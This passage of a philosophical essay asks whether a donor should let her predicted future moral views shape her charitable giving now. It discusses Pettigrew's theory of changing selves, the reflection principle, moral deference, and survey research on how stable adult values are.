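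That is a reasonable worry, but discounting in this way defeats much of the theory's purpose. Pettigrew wanted to give later selves a say because they may disagree with the present one. With this discounting, the more they disagree, the less influence they have, so they would seldom overrule the present self. Pettigrew can reply that nobody has to set the weights this way, since he doesn't think even equal weights are irrational.

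Past selves can also have a claim if they made sacrifices that benefit the person now. Suppose that at twenty the donor gave up holidays and evenings to pay for the training that led to her present salary. She cared much more about people than about animals then, so she would have scored the animal charity 2 and the health charity 8. If she gives that self a weight of 0.25, her present self 0.45 and her future self 0.3, the two charities tie at 6.2. If she left out her past self and still gave her future self 0.3, the animal charity would stay well ahead.

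Strohmaier and Messerli hesitate to bring gratitude and similar moral ideas into a theory of rational choice, and ask whether a strong moral anti-realist could use such a theory at all. A subjectivist can if she cares about repaying her younger self, but otherwise it is hard to see why the debt would bind her.

### Fernando's pension

Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that the theory can help people much with hard decisions, because it puts so few limits on the weights. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He now wants to sign, but he knows that by then he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. Burri points out that the weighted average recommends this only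 if Fernando gives enough weight to his present self, and nothing in the rational part of the theory requires him to.

Pettigrew can appeal to connectedness, since Fernando is more closely connected to himself as he is now than to himself in retirement. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should refuse to sign and keep the money for portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and should count for more. She notes that the theory could easily accommodate this, because anyone may add further reasons for setting the weights, but part of her complaint is that it can accommodate almost anything. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

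Pettigrew also replies to an objection Ahmed made to Parfit, that people are open to exploitation if they care less about later selves to whom they are less connected. The donor might pay a lawyer at forty to lock her savings into an animal trust, then pay again at sixty to have them released, which would leave her where she started except for two legal bills. Pettigrew answers that being open to exploitation does not make a person irrational. That seems right in the donor's case. She may have to put up with some waste, as she would if she paid for a campaign against cages and later paid to undo it.

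### Why should a moral opinion have a vote?

In *Choosing for Changing Selves, by Richard Pettigrew*, Bykvist (2021) asks a more basic question. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, he examines whether Pettigrew's picture of the person justifies treating an individual's decision like a group's. That justification is most doubtful when the person's selves disagree about morality.

Neutrality about time is most convincing when it concerns a person's own welfare. A toothache at sixty matters because somebody will be in pain. Most of Pettigrew's examples involve the person's own welfare, at least in part. Aneri will have to do the job she chooses, and if Pettigrew adopts a child, his later self will have to care for it. But whether the donor's money goes to hens or to patients makes very little difference to how her own life goes at sixty. Her choice mainly affects the hens and the patients,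 and how much they gain does not depend on what she thinks of them twenty years later.

The argument about fairness also looks weaker here. If the donor's neighbour would rather she gave to the health charity, he has no complaint when she gives to the animals, because it is her money and he is no worse off. Her older self needs a ground for complaint that the neighbour lacks. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Cardiff blog Open for Debate, relied on the fact that present choices affect future selves. This is a good reason for the donor not to give her pension fund to the animals, but it is less clear why it should give her older self a say over which charity gets a gift she can comfortably afford this year.

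At sixty she may be distressed to think that she wasted £10,000 on poultry while children were dying of malaria. Her distress would be part of her welfare, but then she should count the distress and not the opinion that caused it. The distress would count for very little, since she would not normally take money away from thousands of hens to spare herself a few unhappy evenings.

Some philosophers think a person's life goes better whenever they get what they want, even if they never find out. On this view, her moral wishes at sixty count toward her welfare, and a gift to the health charity would be good for her because she will wish she had made it. But it is strange to say that her life goes worse because of a cage on a farm she never visits. A common way to avoid this result is to limit the theory to wishes about a person's own life, but then most of her wishes about hens no longer count.

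Pettigrew could answer that the donor's selves have a tie that she and her neighbour lack, because they make up one person and run one life together. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) compares such a group to craftsmen who each work on a different part of an elaborate clock. The comparison suits someone whose selves want roughly the same thing and are tempted to shirk, but the donor's selves disagree about what to build. And if a self gets a vote because its values are close to hers, a stranger who campaigns for hens is closer to her in values than she will be to herself at sixty. Her older self will share far more of her memories, but it is not obvious why shared memories should give anyone more authority over the treatment of hens.

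A simpler way to be fair to the older self is to let each self decide in turn. Pettigrew describes the present self as holding power for a time before stepping down. The donor at sixty will have her own £10,000 a year, and she can give all of it to the health charity. Friends who share a car often take turns choosing the music, and each can choose only what they like without cheating the others. Taking turns does not help when an earlier decision uses up the later self's turn. Fernando's agreement takes money out of his own pension, and an irrevocable trust might commit the donor's savings for decades. In such cases the older self has a real claim, because the decision takes away money that the older self would have had. But the claim is to a share of the money and the freedom to spend it, and the donor could respect it fully without changing her mind about where this year's gift should go.

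### A future self with vicious values

Suppose the donor expects to become cruel. At sixty she will want hens to suffer, so she will score the animal charity −20, while still giving the health charity 8. The gap in favour of the health charity is then 28 points instead of 4, so she must choose the health charity once the weight on her future values exceeds 6 ÷ (6 + 28), or about 0.18. At a weight of 0.30, she must therefore stop supporting the hens because her future self will hate them, though she would have kept supporting them if her future self were merely less interested in them.

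The case of the man and the pill raised the same problem, and Pettigrew's weights only partly solve it. The donor shares few values with a cruel future self, so she could reduce its weight further. But if that self has any weight at all, strong enough hatred on its part would change her decision. Discounting for distance also treats good and bad changes alike. If she expected to become a saint who gave away nearly everything, that self might be just as distant from her, and she would have to discount it just as heavily.

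The formula allows a weight of zero, but we still need a reason to give zero to the cruel self and more to the one who prefers the health charity. Burri's suggestion about morally better values would provide one, though a subjectivist has to ask by whose standard the values are better. If it is the standard the donor holds at forty, her present values determine which of her future selves count. This is still a little different from ignoring them all. She might think the health charity a decent cause, though not her own, and give some weight to a later self who supports it but none to one who enjoys cruelty. Many people treat their friends' moral opinions in roughly this way. But this tolerance would be one of her present values, and if she lacked it, she could ignore her older self's opinion without being unfair to anyone.

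## Is a predicted change of moral view evidence about what to value now?

Even if the donor is unfair to no one when she ignores her older self's opinion, she may be making a mistake, because at sixty she may know better. She will have had twenty more years to read, argue with people and see what campaigns achieve. If a careful friend had studied the question for twenty years and lost his concern for hens, she would want to know why, and she might become less sure of her own view even before he explained. Perhaps she should treat her older self's opinion the same way.

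### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for such cases in *Belief and the Will* (1984), which he called Reflection. It concerns credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If *A* is some claim, Cr₀ stands for a person's credences now and Cr₁ for their credences at a later time, the rule is

Cr₀(*A*, given that Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

In words, a person who assumes that they will later have a certain confidence in *A* should, on that assumption, have the same confidence in it now. People seldom know exactly how confident they will be, but the rule implies that their present confidence should equal the average of the levels they might come to have, weighted by how likely they think each one is. In an example from Pettigrew, someone who thinks they are equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday should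 be 65% confident today.

People can expect to learn something without knowing which way it will move them. A patient waiting for a test result may be sure that it will sharply change how worried she is. But if she expected it to make her more worried on average, she would already have reason to be more worried. Pettigrew describes Effie, who is twenty and undecided about joining the army. She gives army life a score of 5, her best estimate of its value, and knows that by thirty she will score it either 8.2 or 1.8, with equal probability. The average of those scores is still 5, so the forecast gives her no reason to change her score now, although she is certain to change it later.

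### Drugs, forgotten dinners and persuasive magicians

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which following the rule would be foolish. David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it should not start believing now that they can fly. William Talbott imagines a person eating spaghetti who knows that they will later forget what they had. Because they will remember only that they eat spaghetti one night in ten, they will then be 10% confident that they had it tonight. This gives them no reason to doubt, during the meal, that they are eating spaghetti.

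In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that if he reports heads, you will be certain of it. He will be right whenever he knows and half the time when he is guessing, so his report has a 95% chance of being right. If you learned now that you will become certain of heads, you should therefore be only 95% confident of heads.

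Briggs generalises from such cases by adding a correction:

Cr₀(*A*, given that Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*.

Here *D* is the amount by which the person expects their later credence to be too high for the evidence they will then have. In Persi's case it is 0.05. It is zero for someone who is certain that they will learn only truths and will conditionalise on them, which means adopting the credence they now have on the assumption that the new evidence is true. Briggs shows that, for such a person, van Fraassen's original rule follows from the laws of probability and a few idealising assumptions.

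Replying to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) compared most of their examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. Few people would therefore now tell the donor to defer to a later opinion caused by a drug. The difficulty is deciding whether a given change of moral view is more like the effect of a drug or of reading a good book.

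Two of Briggs's other cases are closer to the donor's. One, adapted from Luc Bovens, is about a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs thinks she should become less confident now, before the contrary evidence arrives, at least if she expects that evidence not to be misleading. Similarly, the donor has watched older friends lose interest in farm animals, and if their reasons were good, she should take them into account now rather than wait until she is sixty.

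The other case is about an agnostic who may study for a doctorate at "William James University", where all the professors think people may to some extent choose what to believe. She expects that she would believe in God by the time she left. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards of evidence, she should ignore this forecast. If she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, she should become more confident now that God exists. If she expects some of both, her confidence should rise by less. Moral change is often like this, because it can alter a person's standards for judging moral arguments. At sixty the donor may think she has outgrown sentimentality, though at forty she would call the same change a loss of feeling. She cannot use Briggs's formula to find out which description is correct, because she has to judge *D* by her present standards.

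### From 80% to 60%

Suppose that the donor treats her concern for animals as a belief. She is 80% confident that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and she thinks that by sixty she is equally likely to be 90% or 30% confident of it. Her expected future credence is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

If she expects to reach either opinion by learning truths and reasoning well, she should lower her confidence to 60% today. She can stay at 80% only if she thinks that part of the change will not be a response to evidence.

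Briggs's correction shows how large that part must be. Suppose she would fully trust a rise to 90%. If *x* is the confidence she ought to have on learning that she will end up at 30%, then

80% = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × *x*, so *x* = 70%.

She therefore has to regard a future credence of 30% as 40 points too low for the evidence. This could be reasonable if there is one chance in five that good arguments would cause the fall, and four in five that fatigue and new friends would cause it while the evidence still supported 80%. Then *x* = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%, and she can keep her present credence. But she needs independent grounds for these estimates. If her only objection to the fall is that it would take her away from her present view, she is using agreement with that view to decide whether a change of mind is learning or error.

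Van Fraassen defended his rule by describing how a bookmaker could take money from anyone who breaks it. Suppose a judge could settle the moral question. Today the donor pays £70 for a ticket worth £100 if animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. She gets a refund if she does not end up 30% confident that it does. She also bets £20, at even odds, that she will end up at 30%. If she does, the bookmaker offers her £30 for the ticket, which then seems fair to her, so she sells it. She loses £40 on the ticket and wins £20 on the bet. If she ends up at 90%, she gets her refund but loses the £20 bet, so she is £20 worse off in both cases.

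Briggs thinks that these bets exploit a person's doubts about their future self and do not reveal a contradiction in their current beliefs. That seems right, since the same bookmaker could make money from someone about to take the flying drug, and that person should not respond by believing they can fly. *Diachronic Dutch Books* claims that many of Briggs's examples need adjusting but agrees that someone can break the rule without being incoherent. So the donor may stay at 80%, provided she distrusts the process that would take her to 30%.

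Now suppose she foresees a steady slide towards the average opinion, from 80% at forty to 70% at fifty and 60% at sixty. If she would be learning throughout, she should move to 60% now and expect no further change on balance. If she would not be learning, the slide gives her no reason to leave 80% at any age. Her evidence cannot support 80% now while giving her good reason to expect that it will support 60% later. Similarly, investors who expect a share price to fall next week sell this week. A predictable drift towards average human morality therefore never justifies a later adjustment that is not already justified today.

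(A smaller credence need not mean a smaller gift. Suppose the animal charity prevents five times as much suffering per pound as the health charity, and that animal suffering matters either as much as human suffering or not at all. Under the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the animal charity wins by 4 to 1 at 80%, by 3 to 1 at 60%, and still by 1.5 to 1 at 30%.)

A change of view can be reasonable even if it does not track evidence. Pettigrew imagines evidence about a stock market crash that is complicated enough to allow any credence between 44% and 47%. Someone might drift from 45% to 46% in two hours without learning anything, and both opinions would be reasonable. If the evidence about animals also allows more than one view, the donor can accept that her later view is reasonable and still have no reason to adopt it now. Some philosophers deny that evidence ever allows more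 than one view, and they would say that at least one of her two opinions must be a mistake.

### Evidence of what?

A moral realist can treat the donor's later view as evidence of the moral truth if twenty years of reading and argument make her better at finding it. The forum author does not believe in such a truth, and so cannot treat her later view as evidence of it.

Even if there is no moral truth, the donor's later attitudes might help her discover her present attitudes. If she stopped caring about hens the first time a new friend teased her about them, she might conclude that she had never cared as much as she thought. But that would be evidence about her psychology at forty, and it would matter only because she is guided by her present values.

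A subjectivist who goes by her idealised values has more to be uncertain about, and the 80% would be her confidence that those values give animal and human suffering equal importance. Her view at sixty is evidence about this if she will be better informed or will have thought harder by then, and the calculation that produced 60% works as it does for a realist. So the claim that a person may ignore their future values is much easier to defend for a subjectivist who goes by present attitudes than for one who goes by idealised attitudes.

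Non-cognitivists who take moral claims to express attitudes, such as disapproval, are often called expressivists. Philosophers disagree about whether an expressivist can make sense of having a mistaken moral view. Simon Blackburn tries to explain how one can in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires such things as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he sees that other people form bad opinions when they lack them. It would be smug to assume that he never lacks them himself. On this account, when the donor thinks "I may be wrong about hens", she is thinking that some improvement in these respects might lead her to give up her view. A predicted change is then a sign of error if she regards the process behind it as an improvement, as she would regard reading more about hens but not getting tired.

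Andy Egan objects to Blackburn's account in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007). Suppose the donor's concern for hens would survive every change that she would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, it seems, she cannot be wrong about hens. But if a farmer's indifference to hens would survive every change that *he* would count as an improvement, she can still think that he is wrong, because she judges him by her own standards. She therefore has a guarantee against the deepest kind of moral error that she must deny to him, which looks like the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid. The farmer has the same reason to claim the guarantee for himself and deny it to her.

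Blackburn replies that what a person would count as an improvement may differ from what really is one. The donor can reasonably suspect that her own standards are defective, but an expressivist still has to explain what attitude she is expressing when she suspects this, since by hypothesis no change she now admires would lead her to drop her view.

The dispute matters little if she expects facts about how hens live to change her mind, since she already admires being well informed. It matters a great deal if, like the student at William James University, she expects her standards to change too. If at sixty she would call indifference to hens a kind of maturity, she has to decide now whether it would be, and on Blackburn's account she can decide only by her present standards.

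### From beliefs to desires

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) applies a similar rule to desires. He suggests that rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. He calls a version of this idea Desire Reflection and uses it to test theories of rational choice. He argues that evidential decision theory, on which people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they were going to perform, violates Desire Reflection. Causal decision theory, on which people should choose the act with the best expected effects, does not violate it.

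*Desire Reflection*, a 2008 blog post, questions this use of the principle because the rule for desires seems to follow from the rule for beliefs. An act's desirability here means how good the person expects things to be if they do it. New information can raise or lower it, but if the person knows they will respond rationally to it, its average effect should be zero. Suppose the donor scores the animal charity 10 and is waiting for a report on whether its campaigns work. If she thinks the report is equally likely to raise her score to 12 or lower it to 4, her expected score is 8, so she should already be scoring the charity 8.

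The report would change her opinion of the charity but not what she basically cares about. Strohmaier and Messerli describe more basic changes of preference, and *No Regrets* explains in a note that Desire Reflection does not rule out foreseeable changes of taste. So the donor should take account now of any doubts about the charity that she expects good evidence to give her. But if she simply expects to stop caring about hens, Desire Reflection gives her no reason to care less today.

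### Being glad afterwards

People often consult their later preferences, which can seem sensible but can also mislead them. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) recalls deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. She then considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one now, she will love him, be glad that he exists and not wish that she had waited. But it would be a bad idea for her to conclude from this that she should have a baby at fourteen.

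Her gladness would be neither irrational nor based on misleading evidence, so this case differs from the flying drug case. If she waits until she is thirty, she will presumably love the child she has then and be glad she waited. The same reasoning would therefore support both having a baby now and waiting.

Harman formulates a principle that might seem to justify such reasoning. Under this principle, people should prefer something now if they reasonably believe that they will reasonably prefer it later, and that they will then be in no worse position to know the facts or judge values. She rejects the principle because attachment to someone can make a new preference reasonable. Once the girl has a son, her love for him makes it reasonable to prefer the life that includes him, even if she would have been a better mother to another child later. At fourteen she has no son, so she does not yet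 have this reason. Her later preference does not show that having a baby at fourteen was the right choice, because she will not have discovered anything about the choice that she could not have known when she made it.

Pettigrew also thinks the girl's argument is bad, but he would reject the one about the paper too, at least without further premises. He thinks people who reason like this should instead ask how much they would value each outcome if they had chosen it, not whether they would then prefer it to the alternative. He imagines a research canteen with two menus. The first offers lemon sorbet, preceded by a pill that makes diners love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second offers chocolate ice cream, preceded by a pill that makes them hate both, but chocolate slightly less. Diners will prefer chocolate to sorbet whichever menu they pick, but Pettigrew thinks they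 should pick the sorbet because they will love what they get.

Harman's explanation is more useful to the donor because it does not depend on Pettigrew's theory of averaging over selves. Suppose the donor gives this year's money to the health charity and at sixty meets a young woman whose life it saved. The donor will rightly be very glad that she gave it. But if she had given the money to the animal charity, she might have visited a sanctuary, become attached to some of the hens, and been glad of that gift instead. She can foresee both reactions today, and neither is evidence of whether patients or hens matter more.

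Later gladness is still sometimes good evidence, as in Harman's first example. Someone who stays in to work may know from experience that the wish to see a film will pass and that they will be proud of having finished the paper. In that case, their later self sees the evening more clearly. The donor would need a similar reason to think she will see the treatment of hens more clearly at sixty.

### The opinion of the average person

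If the donor expects to become more like other people, she can find out what she will think in twenty years by asking them now. Most would give farm animals little or nothing. If she would treat her own later indifference as evidence, it is hard to see why she should ignore theirs.

Adam Elga considers future selves and other people together in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that people should give equal weight to the opinions of anyone they think is as likely to be right as they are, setting aside the disagreement. Elga says this need not pull everyone towards the average, because people who disagree about something like abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, which gives each side reasons to think the other a poor judge. The donor could think the same of people who also disagree with her about pain and about whether species matters. But someone with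 strange opinions on all these questions could dismiss everyone else this way, so the donor should be wary of doing it too easily.

In an example that Pettigrew takes from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, ten people in a room judge whether various claims are true. On each claim, nine agree and are right, and each person is the odd one out a tenth of the time. You judge that a claim is true, so you are 90% confident of it. You then ask one of the others at random, who disagrees. There was a 10% chance that you were the odd one out, in which case anyone you asked would disagree, and a 10% chance that you were in the majority and would ask the odd one out (9/10 × 1/9). These are equally likely, so your confidence should fall to 50%. If the other person had agreed, it should have risen to 100%. Pettigrew notes that the other nine could be your own future selves. An opinion's weight as evidence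 depends on how reliable its holder is, whether that is a stranger or your future self.

Reliability is harder to establish in ethics. Sarah McGrath points out that people can check a weather forecaster against the weather but have no independent way of checking a supposed moral expert. Asking many people doesn't guarantee a reliable answer either. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. Most people eat chicken and have learned their attitudes to it from one another, so their errors about hens may well be in the same direction. The donor may have her own bias, though, if most of her friends are campaigners.

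Philosophers also disagree about whether people should defer to others on moral questions at all. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that someone who merely takes another person's word for what is right does not understand why it is right, and that this understanding matters. David Enoch defends deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), partly with an example about war. A man tends to support his country's wars when they begin and turn against them later, while his friend opposes them from the start. Enoch thinks the man should rely on his friend's judgement when the next war begins, because working everything out for himself is not worth the risk of supporting a serious wrong.

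In Enoch's example, a predicted change of moral view seems to be evidence because the man has been through the change several times and thinks, looking back, that his later opinions were better. The donor, by contrast, has never been sixty and can rely only on her friends' example. If they can explain what changed their minds, she can weigh their reasons now.

She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she has already lowered her confidence from 90% to 80% because so many people disagree with her. If she then drifts to 60% over the next twenty years only because she spends more time among those people, her later opinion is largely a copy of theirs. It gives her no reason to lower her confidence again, either now or when she is sixty.

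## Do people's moral values move toward the average over a lifetime?

The donor expects to drift toward other people's view of hens because she has watched her friends do so. *Why I Don't Account for Moral Uncertainty* also predicts that its author will end up nearer to average human morality, but doesn't say why. One possible reason is purely statistical: people who are unusual in any respect tend to be less unusual when measured again. Another is that people may become more conventional as they age.

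### Regression to the mean

In the 1880s Francis Galton noticed that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but less so than they are. Something similar happens whenever two sets of measurements are imperfectly correlated. The people with the most extreme scores on the first occasion have less extreme ones, on average, on the second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Let *r* be the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the first score predicts the second perfectly and 0 if it is no guide at all. If the mean and the spread of scores stay the same, then

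expected later score = mean + *r* × (present score − mean).

Suppose a survey scores people's concern for farm animals from 0 to 10. The average is 3 and the donor scores 9. If the correlation between scores at forty and at sixty is 0.7, her expected score at sixty is

3 + 0.7 × (9 − 3) = 7.2.

She should expect her score to fall a little, but she would still care far more about hens than most people do. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. People who score 9 at forty will then have a mean score of 7.2 at sixty, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Roughly one in ten of them will still score 9 or more, and fewer than one in five hundred will have fallen to the population average.

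She herself expected a larger drop. She thought that at sixty she would want, on average, £5,000 of her £10,000 to go to farm animals. If each point on the scale corresponds to £1,000 of her giving, regression alone would cause a drop that large only if *r* were one third.

The formula also applies in reverse, so people who score 9 at sixty scored 7.2 on average at forty. While some people moved away from the extremes, others moved toward them, and the population stayed as varied as before. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't pull people toward conventional opinions. The formula gives the score the donor should expect if she knows only her current score, but she knows much more about herself.

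If the mean and the spread can change too, the formula becomes

expected later score = later mean + *r* × (later spread ÷ present spread) × (present score − present mean).

If everyone moved halfway toward the average, the donor would fall from 9 to 6, but the correlation between earlier and later scores would still be a perfect 1. A high correlation over time therefore shows that people keep their positions relative to one another, but not that they stay as far apart as they were.

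### How much of the fall is real?

Some of the drop from 9 to 7.2 may not reflect any change in the donor's values. Chance also affects survey scores, as when people misread a question or answer it the day after seeing a film about battery farms. Far more people have an underlying score of 8 than of 10, so chance is more likely to have raised a score of 9 than lowered it. When the same people answer again, there is no reason to expect chance to raise their scores a second time, so their average would tend to fall.

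*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, by Smallenbroek and Stanciu, gives figures that help to separate noise in people's answers from real change. When people fill in a questionnaire about their basic values twice, six weeks apart, their answers correlate at about 0.75. Few people change their basic values in six weeks, so most of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The average correlation was 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second, which is about the same as over six weeks.

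If 0.75 measures the reliability of the survey, a score of 9 suggests that the donor's underlying score today is only

3 + 0.75 × (9 − 3) = 7.5.

Her expected score at sixty is still 7.2. So of the 1.8 points she seems likely to lose, 1.5 are due to her current score overstating her present values, and only 0.3 are due to a real change in her values.

(This is a rough calculation. The figures come from different groups of people, and twenty years is much longer than four. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report an average correlation of just 0.56 over one to two years, though the studies behind that figure looked at people going through transitions such as migration and raising children.)

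The donor also has better evidence about herself than one questionnaire. If she has given £9,000 a year to animal groups for a decade, a passing mood cannot explain her giving, and her underlying score may well be 9. Correcting the correlation for measurement noise raises it from 0.7 to 0.7 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.93, and her expected score at sixty becomes 8.6.

### Do changes of opinion last?

When people do change their answers, they often change them back. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of how adults' opinions develop. On one, people keep updating their views, and each new view becomes the starting point for the next. On the other, they have settled dispositions by the time they are adults, and events push them off course only temporarily. Kiley and Vaisey used the General Social Survey, which asked the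 same Americans the same questions three times in four years, and fitted this equation to 183 items:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third. The important term is φ, the second answer's share of the weight in that prediction. If people keep updating their views, the second answer is the better predictor and φ rises toward 1. If they have settled dispositions, both answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5.

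For most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If these changes were all temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. The difference is about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good. The figure was below 1% for most of the other items too, and 5% or less for all of them.

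People return to their own baseline. If the donor's settled score is 8 and a documentary raises it to 9 for a few months, she will go back to 8. A survey of many people like her would show regression to the mean, even though none of them would be adopting anyone else's opinion. But if everyone moved toward the population average and kept their relative positions, φ in Kiley and Vaisey's method would not reflect the change. Their results are therefore evidence against frequent, lasting changes of mind, but only indirect evidence against a general drift toward the average.

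*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalysed the same questions with a different statistical model, treating each of the survey's three panels separately. Settled dispositions explained the responses better in 71% of 536 cases, lasting change did in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Vaisey and Kiley think lasting change mostly follows major public events.

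But four years is much shorter than the twenty the donor is thinking about. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) examined 428 measures from six long-running surveys in five countries, including some surveys that had followed people for decades. It found lasting changes on most measures, but they were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that the average change in Lersch's data was about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On the donor's scale, that would be about 0.3 points by the time she is sixty, whereas she expects a fall of 4 points.

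An average like this can hide a few people who change a great deal. Edelmann and colleagues used 609 items from seven surveys to estimate how much lasting change contributes to the differences between adults. They set aside random fluctuations and compared the changes people made during each survey with the differences at its start. Change accounted for less than 10% of the total on average, and for almost nothing on questions about abortion, civil liberties and trust. They could not tell whether many people had changed slightly or a few had changed a lot. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports that allowing for systematic change did little to improve predictions of people's answers to several questions in a long British survey.

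Kiley and Vaisey found no lasting change at all on more than a third of the items they tested, but they found some on all six questions about gay rights. Between 2006 and 2014, many American politicians came to support gay marriage, and some voters changed their minds too. An American who supported gay marriage in the 1980s was far from the average then, but she could have become much more typical by 2014 without changing her mind, because the average had moved toward her. The same could happen to the donor if other people begin to care about hens.

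### Do people become more alike as they age?

Psychologists who study how values change over a lifetime often use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts ten basic values into four groups. Self-transcendence is concern for other people and for nature, and its opposite is self-enhancement, the desire for success and power. Conservation includes tradition, conformity and security, and its opposite is openness to change. The donor's concern for hens presumably belongs under self-transcendence, though the questionnaires ask about things like helpfulness and protecting the environment.

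Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, surveyed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 in New Zealand over three years and found that their priorities were "highly stable". Older people cared more about self-transcendence and conservation than younger people did. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu point out that when Milfont and colleagues compared people with their own earlier answers, the importance of self-transcendence had declined on average. The decline was larger before forty and after sixty-five than in between. Older New Zealanders may have cared more about others all their lives because of when they grew up, rather than coming to care more with age.

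Longer studies in Germany found the opposite trend. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used records of 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years, and of 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years. In both groups, self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, while self-enhancement became less important. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, a study of 864 people over four yearly surveys, also found trends consistent with a gradual move toward more inclusive values.

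The activists are a useful comparison for the donor because they also had unusually strong moral commitments. Concern for others became more important to them, the opposite of what we would expect if such people usually tired of their ideals. But they were about 28 on average when the measurements began, so the study provides little evidence about the years between forty and sixty. Activists who had lost interest in the peace movement may also have been less willing to keep filling in questionnaires about it.

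*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands for twelve years and found that mainly the youngest generation's values changed. The sample included only people who had answered every time. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who used 10,860 people from the same survey, warn that this may have favoured people with strong social values. They found that values keep changing until late adulthood, though more in younger people.

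None of this shows that people become more alike. If everyone's concern for others rises by a point, the donor's rises too, and she is as far from the average as before. To test the forum author's prediction, researchers would need to check whether the spread of values narrows as a generation ages. The theory of personality that Smallenbroek and Stanciu use could support either result. It holds that people mature into reliable members of society, which might make them more similar, and that they commit to their own identities over time, which should make them more different.

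In *Do People Really Become More Conservative as They Age?* (2020), Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing used a survey that followed Americans from 1965 to 1997 and found that most people's politics were stable. Among those who did change, liberals were more likely to become conservative than conservatives were to become liberal. Becoming more conservative moves someone well to the left of most voters toward the average, but it moves someone already to the right of them further away.

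### Activists who stay and donors who leave

In the summer of 1964, several hundred volunteers, many of them white students from the North, went to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in "freedom schools". About twenty years later, the sociologist Doug McAdam used their application forms to trace more than three hundred of the applicants. Some had gone to Mississippi, and others had been accepted but had withdrawn. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), he reports that those who went remained further to the left and more active in politics than those who had withdrawn.

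This is hard to reconcile with the idea that idealists inevitably become ordinary. But McAdam compared two groups of people, not the same people's values at twenty and forty, so the volunteers might all have moved somewhat toward the average. The people who withdrew may also have been less committed from the start. His explanation is still plausible. The volunteers made friends in the movement, and many stayed in touch with activists and went on to other campaigns, which gave them reasons to keep their views.

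The survey evidence fits this explanation. Vaisey and Kiley found signs of lasting change in half of their cases about religious behaviour and 41% of those about social behaviour, compared with 16% overall. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and the friends make it easier to keep going. The donor's values at sixty may depend more on whether she still spends her evenings with animal campaigners than on how unusual her opinions were at forty.

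Her own evidence comes from friends who have lost interest, and people in effective altruism have tried to collect such evidence more systematically. *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), an EA Forum post by Joey Savoie, reports on 38 people he knew who had been giving a substantial share of their money or time. Over five years, around half left or began contributing much less. Later estimates, based on things like event attendance or survey responses, also mostly measure involvement.

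These figures are weak evidence about people's moral values. People may stop giving because they have a baby, lose their job or fall out with the group, even though they care about the cause as much as before. They may also leave a standing order running for years after they have stopped caring. Since most people give nothing to campaigns for hens, anyone who stops giving behaves more like the average person, whether or not their values have changed.

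### Can people foresee their own changes?

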